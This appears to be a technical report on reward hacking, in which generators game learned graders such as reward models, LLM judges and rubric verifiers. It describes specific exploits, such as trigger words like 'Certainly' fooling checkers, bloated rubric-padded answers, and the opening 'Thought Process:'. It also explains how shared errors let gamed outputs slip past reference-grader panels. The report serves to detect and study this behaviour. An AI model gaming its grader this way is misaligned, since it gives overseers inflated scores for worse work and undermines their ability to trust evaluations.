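# Detecting when a model has gamed its learned grader

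## What it means to game a learned grader

Developers of AI systems often cannot measure what they want from a model. No formula can measure whether an answer is helpful or medical advice is sound, and paying people to mark millions of outputs costs too much. So developers use a *learned grader*, a second model trained to score outputs. The model that produces the outputs is the *generator* (called the *policy* in reinforcement learning). Developers train the generator to get higher scores, or pick the outputs that score higher.

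Every learned grader makes mistakes, and a process that favours high scores also favours outputs that the grader overrates. A rising score can therefore come from better outputs, from outputs that exploit the grader's errors, or from both. *Gaming*, which much of the literature calls reward hacking or overoptimisation, is when the score rises because of those errors. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes the same problem in benchmark scores and safety metrics.

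### Kinds of grader, and two ways to optimise against them

A *reward model* is trained on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Training fits a network that gives each response a score r, so that the predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Because this formula depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, and a score of 7 can only be interpreted relative to the model's other scores.

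A *language-model judge* needs no comparisons of its own. A developer gives an existing language model the prompt, the response and some marking instructions, and uses its verdict as the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the target is then one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of grader error, cites judges with blind spots so crude that they approved a response consisting of a single colon.

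A *rubric verifier* grades a response against a list of weighted criteria specific to the prompt, deciding yes or no on each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found generators exploiting such verifiers during training. It calculates the score by adding the weights of the desirable criteria a response meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. For example, a medical question might have 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for giving the dose and 2 for not recommending a needless scan. A response that names the right drug, omits the dose and recommends no scan earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the verifier wrongly credits the dose, the score rises to 1.0.

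Outside language modeling, chemists and biologists use *property predictors*, models trained on laboratory measurements to estimate properties such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. A model that generates molecules can game a property predictor in the same way.

The simpler way to optimise against a grader is *best-of-n sampling*. The generator produces n outputs, the grader scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the generator.

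*Reinforcement learning* changes the generator. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and the rest less likely, and repeats the process over many steps. Developers often add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator's output distribution has moved from where it started.

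Best-of-n can only exploit a grader error that the generator's outputs already trigger, while reinforcement learning can make a rare output the usual one. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, 94% of a generator's outputs became "Thought Process:", an opener that the judge tended to accept. In both methods, the grader that supplies the score is the *training grader*, and its score is the *proxy score* because it stands in for something else.

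### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

*True quality* is what the designers want the score to measure, and usually nobody can observe it. *Bias* is error tied to some feature of the output, such as length, flattery or self-praise, and it recurs whenever that feature appears. *Noise* is error with no pattern that a generator could learn. Gaming is optimisation that raises the average bias while average true quality stalls or falls. An *exploit* is a specific feature that the grader overrates and that the generator has learned to produce. The researchers could track true quality, bias and noise separately because they had planted the biases in the judge, whereas in ordinary training only their sum, the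 score, is visible.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two faults within the bias term. A verifier can misread a response, as with the missing dose above, or it can apply the rubric perfectly while the rubric leaves out something important, such as a penalty for false statements. Both faults raise the score without raising quality, but a more accurate verifier fixes only the misreading.

In this setting, a grader's bias matters only when it differs from one output to the next. If a judge gives every response two points too many, GRPO subtracts the two points along with the rest of the group average, and best-of-n picks the same winner.

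Random grading errors are less dangerous than systematic ones. Suppose a pass-or-fail grader randomly passes wrong answers with probability a and fails right answers with probability b. The average reward is then a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a right one. Training responds to the difference, 1 − a − b. If both error rates are 20%, the learning signal is 0.6 times as strong as it would be with a perfect grader, but it still favors right answers.

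Experiments mostly support this. Gupta and Joshi report one in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when trained on clean rewards. But a model from another family collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, and under a fixed training budget, random errors can lower final accuracy as well as delay it.

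Systematic errors in a grader can do more harm than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal arithmetic with a correct checker, then deliberately added errors to it. Random errors and systematic rejections of right answers mainly slowed learning. But when the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to below 1%, compared with 86% in training without added errors.

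The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen. That rate measures how often the generator triggers the error by accident, which training can change. So whether a grader with 95% accuracy on a fixed test set is safe to train against depends on what the 5% it misgrades looks like and whether the generator can learn to produce it.

Gaming in this sense also differs from *tampering*, where a model rewrites the tests, edits the log or overwrites the file that holds its score. Gupta and Joshi list access to the grader or its environment as a separate point where errors enter. Detecting tampering mostly involves guarding files and permissions. A generator that games a grader submits ordinary outputs and leaves the grader and its files intact, so the only evidence is in the outputs, their scores and the generator itself. The rest of this report does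 not cover tampering.

### The best of sixteen

A small calculation shows how much of a score can be bias. Suppose the true quality of a generator's outputs and the grader's bias are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and there is no noise. A developer samples 16 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

Variances add, so the score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118. The largest of 16 independent normal draws is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen output scores about 1.97 above average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when the variables are independent and normal, the gain divides between them in proportion to their variances. Quality accounts for 1 part in 1.25 of the variance, or 80%, so 1.58 of the rise is quality and 0.39 is bias.

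If the bias has a standard deviation of 2 instead, the winner's score rises by 3.95, twice as much as before, but its quality rises by only 0.79.

| Standard deviation of bias | Rise in score | Part due to quality | Part due to bias | Rise in the score's own standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
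| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 | 1.77 |

The worst grader in the table produces the largest rise in score. Looking at the whole distribution of scores does not help a developer, because the winner is 1.77 standard deviations above average in every row. The raw size of the rise would help only if the developer knew how widely true quality varies, which nobody can observe. The developer therefore cannot distinguish the 0.5 case from the 2 case by score alone.

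Noise of the same size would fool the developer too, at first. Replace the bias of 0.5 with noise of 0.5 and the winner again scores 1.97 above average with 1.58 of real quality. But a second scoring of the same output would bring fresh noise, and the score would drop by 0.39 on average. Bias survives any number of repeats. (A reward model normally returns the same number every time, so repeating it reveals nothing, and for practical purposes all of its error counts as bias.)

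None of the rows shows gaming in the strict sense, since quality rises in all of them. The bias only makes selection less effective. With errors like these, more selection always raises quality at least a little, so quality falls only if something else goes wrong.

### How quality comes to fall

Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper is old, but much of the vocabulary for this problem still comes from it. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the "gold" score. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and optimised GPT-3-series generators against the smaller models. Their main finding was that the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' score, the proxy score, kept rising.

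The gold score under best-of-n followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. It was fitted on samples of up to n = 1,000 and still held when checked at n = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d). Larger reward models had a smaller β for best-of-n, so their gold scores held up longer. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping the run earlier.

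*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same set-up at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt, and varied the number of comparisons M behind the proxy from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, although for the smallest proxy plain log M fit almost equally well. The paper's theory predicts square-root growth for someone choosing among independent normal variables with the help of M comparisons, so the simple picture behind the best-of-16 example is more realistic than it looks. The theory also limits the possible gain. Once the KL divergence passes roughly log M, the comparisons hold no more information about quality, and further optimization risks raising only the proxy score.

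*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives one possible reason why quality would fall rather than level off, which depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When a score is the sum of quality and heavy-tailed error, a very high score most likely comes from an extreme error on an output of ordinary quality. So as the score required for selection rises, the expected quality of the selected outputs falls back to the average of unselected outputs. If the error is independent of quality and sufficiently light-tailed, expected quality instead rises without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

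A KL penalty does not prevent gaming when the grader's error is heavy-tailed. A generator can put a small probability c/t on outputs whose error exceeds t, which raises the average score by about c. As t grows, the KL divergence from the original generator shrinks to zero. In principle, the generator can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost identical to the original.

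Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The scores looked close to normally distributed on ordinary generated text, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence (best-of-16 adds 1.8) and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The models were small and the search covered a small fraction of the possible text, so the results are weak evidence about graders in general. They do suggest that heavy tails are not the usual reason the gold score falls.

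Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that error and quality are not independent. In their example, the grader's errors average zero at every level of quality, but are large for middling outputs and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with lucky errors, and selecting harder for score keeps returning such outputs. Gao and colleagues had offered a more concrete version. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher even at lengths where they are no longer better, and optimisation pushes the generator towards those lengths. Dependence between error and quality seems the more likely explanation for most real graders, though nobody has measured it directly, as Kwa and colleagues did with the tails.

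*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal treatment of whether a designer can choose a proxy that never conflicts with true quality. It calls a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. Its example is a robot that cleans a house of three equally important rooms. Rewarding the robot only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no plan that earns a higher reward is worse by the true measure. Rewarding it only for the attic is not safe, because cleaning just the attic then ranks above cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

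Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if both rank every policy identically. No learned grader meets that standard. But the theorem concerns what could happen under some path of optimisation, including policies that no training run would reach, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. The theorem is a reason to check every run, but it cannot show that a given run has gone wrong.

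Deciding whether gaming has occurred requires a threshold. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) say hacking has occurred when the optimised policy has lower true reward than the policy it started from. Suppose true quality rises by two points in training and then loses one while the proxy keeps climbing. By their definition, no hacking has occurred, because true quality is still one point above where it started. By the definition based on rising bias and stalled or falling quality, gaming began at the peak. The second definition is more useful for monitoring because it gives gaming an *onset*, the training step at which it begins to drive the score. A developer would want to stop there rather than wait until the model is worse than it was before training.

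### Where a check can look

If the score alone cannot show how much of it came from gaming, a developer has to look for evidence in the grader's verdicts, the outputs, and the generator. The developer can check whether another grader would reach the same verdicts. The outputs may have become more alike, drifted away from typical outputs, or scored well because of phrasing that a rewrite would remove. The generator's internal activations and output probabilities may also change when gaming begins.

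Each of these checks makes errors of its own, so its usefulness depends on what it is independent of. A *reference grader* is a second grader used only to check the first. Suppose one scores the winners from the best-of-16 example where the bias is 2. If its errors are unrelated to those of the training grader, it gives an average rise of 0.79 where the training grader gave 3.95, and the gap reveals the bias. If it has the same bias, it also gives 3.95, and the comparison does not reveal that four-fifths of that rise is error. A measure of diversity or a reading of the generator's activations must instead respond to something that the exploit disturbs and that training has not already optimised.

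## Scoring the same outputs with a second grader

The most direct way to look for gaming is to score the same outputs with two graders. A developer saves copies of the generator at regular points in training (checkpoints), collects each checkpoint's responses to a fixed set of prompts, and scores them with both the training grader and a reference grader. Both graders use the same rubric, grading instructions and method of combining verdicts into a score, so any difference between the two scores comes from the graders.

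A single comparison reveals little, because some graders are stricter than others. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this check every 20 training steps and deliberately ignored the size of the gap. They argue that a fixed bias in either grader moves its whole score curve up or down, but cannot make one curve fall while the other rises.

That argument covers graders that differ by a constant offset, but not by a constant ratio. Suppose the reference grader always gives half the training grader's score. If the generator really improves and its training score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, its reference score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the gap triples without any gaming. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of gaming by itself. A reference score that stops rising, or falls, while the training score keeps climbing is much more worrying.

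The check is easiest to interpret when the reference is an answer key. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics, using a language-model judge that did not see the correct answers. In one run, with a 0.5-billion-parameter generator and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%.

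Wang also trained the generators with the answer key as the reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter generator gained about 5 points of accuracy, but the 0.5-billion-parameter one showed no detectable gain. If the smaller model's accuracy had merely stayed flat when the judge supplied the reward, that would not have shown that the judge was at fault, because the training recipe could barely improve this model even with the answer key.

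Most tasks that need a learned grader have no answer key, so the reference has to be another model.

### A weak grader, a strong grader and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues ran a detailed version of this check. They used GRPO to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. All the rubric weights were positive, so the reward was the share of the total weight that the grader credited.

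They trained two models in each domain and changed only the training grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and the strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight OpenAI model. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were never used as reward.

On responses from the untrained generator, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its mistakes were false acceptances, especially in science, where it wrongly accepted 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

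Mixing model families should make the panel less likely to repeat the training grader's mistakes, though the next section shows that this protection is limited. One panel member, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as both training graders.

### The exploitation rate

At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues look at the criteria that the training grader credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that every panel member rejects:

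exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

Here is an invented example with one prompt and ten criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at step 100? | Credited at step 125? | Panel members who reject it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | yes | yes | 3 |
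| 5 | 4 | no | yes | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | no | yes | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | no | yes | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | no | yes | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | no | no | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | yes | no | 3 |

The training score rises from 0.6 (18/30) to 0.9 (27/30). Criteria 5 to 8 are new credits, with a total weight of 10. The whole panel rejects criteria 6 and 8, which account for 4 of that 10, so the exploitation rate is 40%. The experiment calculates this rate over the pooled criteria of 300 test prompts.

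Criterion 4 shows why the formula uses only new credits. The panel rejects it, but the training grader was already crediting it at step 100. Counting every current credit would give 7/27, or 26%, which mixes errors the generator has just begun to trigger with errors the grader may also have made about the untrained model.

Two of the three panel members reject criterion 7, so a majority rule would count it and give an exploitation rate of 60%. The unanimity rule misses a false credit whenever even one member accepts it. The exploitation rate is therefore a lower bound on the true share of new credits that are false, provided the panel is right whenever all three members reject. If all three are too strict in the same way, some unanimous rejections are mistakes, and the rate may exceed the true share.

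The exploitation rate can also rise without any increase in false credits. Suppose a generator earns 60 sound new credits and 40 false ones in one interval, then 20 sound and 40 false in the next. With equal weights, the rate rises from 40% to 67% only because the generator earned fewer sound credits. A developer would still want to know that, but it doesn't mean the generator is getting better at fooling the grader.

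### What happened during training

| Domain | Exploitation rate, weak grader | Exploitation rate, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak grader, the rejection rate was high from the start. In science, the panel rejected 63% of the first new credits, before the generator had much time to learn any exploit, so most of those rejections probably reflect the grader's ordinary inaccuracy. The rise in the rate from its starting value is better evidence of gaming, and it was 26 points in medicine but only 12 in science.

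Training against the weak grader improved the medical model at first. The panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak grader's score kept climbing. Mahmoud and colleagues had only enough compute to run each configuration once, so the 0.02 dip could be chance. But they also trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter generators against the weak grader on the medical prompts, and both showed the same pattern. The exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, even though the larger models earned higher scores from the panel.

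Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, give some outside confirmation. The score of the model trained against the weak grader rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The model trained against the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450. A different model, GPT-4.1, graded these responses, so the decline doesn't depend on the panel or on the training rubrics.

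Yang and colleagues found a larger decline with a single reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and tested it on benchmark prompts outside the training data. In medicine, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score on the same responses climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

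The graders also disagreed almost entirely in one direction. At step 600, the training grader accepted and the reference grader rejected 41.5% of all medical criteria and 43.4% of all science criteria. The reverse happened on 2.5% or less.

### How the graders went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from their four main runs. They had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence why the training grader had made each mistake, then sorted the explanations into three types (the examples here are invented):

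- **Partial credit (36%).** The criterion requires a drug and its dose. The response gives only the drug, and the grader accepts it.
- **Reading between the lines (35%).** The criterion requires a warning that the drug causes drowsiness. The response only advises against driving, and the grader infers the rest.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The criterion requires the signs of dehydration in infants. The response lists the signs in adults, and the grader accepts it because the topic is right.

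The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both and barely changed between domains or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these weaknesses come from rubric grading in general, not from a particular model. If so, a reference grader is likely to make the same kinds of mistakes, though perhaps less often.

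The similarity may be partly an artefact of the method. GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave out all subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each failure, which pushes explanations from medicine and science towards the same few categories. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel whose rejections defined the wrong credits.

### Comparing graders with and without the rubric

Graders that follow the same rubric cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out, such as a penalty for false statements. They may all give a high score, and the exploitation rate would stay low.

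Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in the medical model trained against the strong grader, which had looked fairly healthy until then. They paired its responses with those of the untrained model and had the three panel models compare each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

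The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness. Its overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Its responses had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 9% depended on it being correct or avoiding something. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could go wrong.

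The comparison without the rubric was not neutral, however. Its instructions told the graders to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it also closely describes what was wrong with the trained model. With other instructions, the preference might have been smaller than 78.4%.

The HealthBench results fit the explanation based on missing penalties. HealthBench rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and things to avoid. Graders preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't on 33% of the HealthBench prompts where both comparisons had a winner, compared with 70% for the original prompts.

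*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B in four domains, using two graders that did not see the rubric. The table shows how often each grader preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
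| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reversal appears again in medicine. In writing, both graders agree that training helped, but in science they contradict each other almost completely. A developer who used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro would conclude that the training had worked, while one who used only GPT-5.6-luna would conclude that it had made the model worse. The experiment does not show which grader is right, so a single grader without a rubric is a weak safeguard.

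*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also offers a different explanation for the reversal. Because the score is a weighted sum, a response that omits the one piece of advice that matters can make up the lost points with easy extras. To test this, the researchers kept the same grader but scored the medical models on criteria that physicians had written and that training had not used. Standard training raised the score on the usual rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0.

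They then trained new models with the same criteria, but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the response met all of them. The score on the physicians' criteria was 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the training grader read the whole checklist and gave one overall mark, the score was 36.7. These changes recovered roughly a third of the loss, so the weighted sum seems to be part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for much of the remaining loss. Either way, a second grader that uses the same rubric and the same sum will not reveal the problem.

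### Checking the panel against people

The panel's verdicts are also model outputs, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, about 3,200 in each domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages one score for passes and one for fails, each combining missed cases and false alarms, so a grader cannot score well by passing everything.

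| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training grader | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training grader | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel rejection | 80.5 | 80.3 |

Mahmoud and colleagues note that these scores are in the range of agreement between human graders. But the strong training grader did about as well as the panel. This makes the 15–28% exploitation rates in the strong-grader runs hard to interpret because, judging by these scores, when the grader gives credit and the panel doesn't, either could as easily be wrong. The best reason to trust the panel is that training favored responses that benefited from the training grader's errors, not the panel's.

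The responses in this test came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained generators. So the test shows that the panel can grade ordinary answers, but it doesn't show whether the panel can grade answers shaped by training to score well with a grader. The difference could be large, because the weak and strong graders were only 4 to 6 points apart on this test, yet the weak one gave seven times as many wrong credits in training.

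People are not a perfect standard either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians on 34 HealthBench criteria, using a similar measure on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.62 and the average physician 0.65. On complex responses, the model's score dropped to 0.45 and the physicians' to 0.57.

### Counting disagreements one image at a time

The exploitation rate counts individual disagreements rather than comparing average scores. The reason is easiest to see in image generation, where developers often have several reward models for the same picture. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo against HPS, a reward model that predicts human preferences, and then scored the images with HPS and three other reward models.

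| Reward model | Accuracy at predicting human choices | Average score, before and after | Images that beat the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (used in training) | 72.9% | 0.286 → 0.299 | 88.3% |
| CLIP | 60.3% | 0.337 → 0.350 | 37.1% |
| ICT | 87.6% | 0.897 → 0.899 | 50.1% |
| HP | 88.5% | 0.775 → 0.775 | 41.7% |

The average CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, went up, but only 37% of images scored higher than the original model's image for the same prompt. This can happen when a few images gain a lot and most lose a little. For example, if three images in ten each gain 0.10 and the other seven each lose 0.02, the average rises by 0.016.

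Ba and colleagues propose two measures that count images instead. The *Joint Domination Rate* is the share of images that score at least as well as the original on every reward model and better on at least one. The *Joint Collapse Rate* is the share that the original beats by the same standard. For the HPS run, these rates were 8.0% and 3.1%.

If the four reward models' preferences were independent, the win rates in the table would give a Joint Domination Rate of 0.883 × 0.371 × 0.501 × 0.417, or 6.8%. The observed 8.0% is only slightly higher. With four graders, a low rate is therefore normal unless most of the individual win rates are high. The choice of graders also matters. CLIP picks the image that people prefer only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so a loss on CLIP is weak evidence that an image is worse.

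The Joint Collapse Rate is a poor way to detect gaming of a single grader. Gaming HPS raises the HPS score, and an image with a higher HPS score cannot count as a joint collapse, however much its other scores fall. Ba and colleagues trained four models against one reward model each, and the one trained on HPS had the lowest collapse rate. The Joint Domination Rate is more useful here, as long as some of the reward models were not used in training.

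Simpler statistics did not identify the gamed reward model either. In another run, human experts saw the model begin to game HPS at step 200. The mean and spread of the scores did not clearly change at that point. The KL divergence of the scores from a reference distribution jumped, but for all four reward models at once.

### What the check costs

Reference graders are usually too expensive to grade every training response. Yang and colleagues say theirs costs 20 times as much as the training grader. Occasional checks are more affordable. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, five passes through 12,519 prompts with 16 responses each required about a million gradings. Having three panel members grade 300 responses at each of 20 checkpoints takes 18,000 gradings. If each of these costs 20 times as much as a training grading, the checks add about 36% to the grading bill.

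A developer could save money by checking 100 prompts every 50 steps, which would add about 6% to the cost, but the estimates would be noisier and the onset of gaming harder to locate. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal that uses the generator's own probabilities and needs no panel.

A developer with enough money could train against the reference grader instead, but would then need another grader as the reference. A better training grader does not remove that need, since Gupta and Joshi describe a generator that was trained against a reasoning judge and produced outputs that also fooled the reference judge.

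### Disagreement without gaming

Two graders can give very different scores to a model that has not gamed either of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored an untrained model on the physicians' criteria with two graders, and got 54.1 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 33.7 from GPT-5.6-luna. The two graders still ranked eleven models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.84), so GPT-5.6-luna was just stricter.

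Individual verdicts also differ before training starts. For 27.5% of the physicians' criteria tested on the untrained model's responses, a grader from the same family as the training grader gave a pass and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a fail. After training, the figure was 44–46%. Only the increase could be due to gaming, so a developer needs to measure the graders' disagreement before training.

A difference in the graders' scoring preferences is harder to rule out when its effect grows as the outputs change. Suppose the reference grader penalizes long answers, and training makes the answers longer because they are more thorough. The reference score falls while the training score rises, which is the same pattern that gaming produces. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about fixed bias does not cover this case.

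A developer can test whether a grader's taste for some feature explains a low score by changing that feature. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the response limit in training, which made the medical answers 42% shorter. They scored 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the longer answers, so length alone did not explain the low score. Yang and colleagues examined the responses and found that those from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which makes it much less plausible that the graders merely differ in taste.

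Sometimes only people can settle a disagreement between the two graders. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric criteria, where balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85% and guessing would give 50%. A reference grader may therefore be least reliable on the cases that the check depends on. If a developer can collect only a few hundred human labels, it is probably best to use them on criteria where the graders disagree.

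## How errors shared between graders hide gaming

A reference grader misses any exploit that it overrates as much as the training grader does. A *shared error* is a mistake that two models make on the same outputs more often than expected by chance, given their accuracy. The best-of-16 example can show how much gaming a given amount of shared error hides.

### How much of the inflation is visible

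Suppose both graders respond to the same true quality q, but each adds its own bias:

training score = q + b₁

reference score = q + b₂

The two biases have the same variance σ² and a correlation of r. Quality is independent of both, and all three are normally distributed. The developer keeps the output with the highest training score.

When variables are jointly normal, selecting for a high value of one raises the average of each of the others in proportion to its covariance with the selected one. The covariance of b₁ with the training score is σ², and the covariance of b₂ with it is rσ². So if selection raises b₁ by B on average, it raises b₂ by rB. Writing Q for the average gain in quality:

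rise in training score = Q + B

rise in reference score = Q + rB

gap = (1 − r)B

Quality cancels out of the gap, which is what makes the comparison useful. Unfortunately, the shared part of the bias cancels too.

With r = 0.6, only 40% of the inflation is visible. When the bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, B is 0.39 and the gap is about 0.16. When the standard deviation is 2, B is 3.16 and the gap is about 1.26. The table shows how this larger case changes with r. True quality rises by 0.79 for every r.

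| Correlation r | Rise in reference score | Visible gap | Hidden inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 3.16 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 2.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 2.69 | 1.26 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 3.63 | 0.32 | 2.84 |
| 1 | 3.95 | 0 | 3.16 |

A developer can't calculate the inflation from a gap of 1.26 without knowing r. The same gap could come from 1.26 points of inflation if r is 0, or from 12.6 points if r is 0.9. As long as r isn't negative and both graders respond equally to quality, the inflation is at least as large as the gap. A gap near zero suggests little inflation only if the developer has a separate reason to think r is low.

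### Why a larger panel doesn't fix this

An obvious response is to average many reference graders. Suppose there are K of them, each with error variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average combines K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

variance of the average = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)rσ²]/K² = σ²[r + (1 − r)/K]

Adding graders shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so the variance never falls below rσ². With r = 0.6, that minimum is 60% of one grader's variance. Three graders bring the variance down to 73% and nine to 64%.

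Averaging helps even less with detecting gaming than this suggests. If every panel member's bias has correlation r with the training grader's bias, each member's score and the panel average are inflated by rB. The expected gap between the training grader's score and the panel average is then (1 − r)B regardless of panel size, and adding members only makes the measurement of that gap less noisy.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far the errors of real panels are from independent. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

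A formula from survey sampling, due to Leslie Kish, converts this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = K/[1 + (K − 1)r] = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

This is the reciprocal of the averaging formula, and it cannot exceed 1/r, or about 2.6 votes here. Five judges already supplied nearly 2 of the 2.2 votes.

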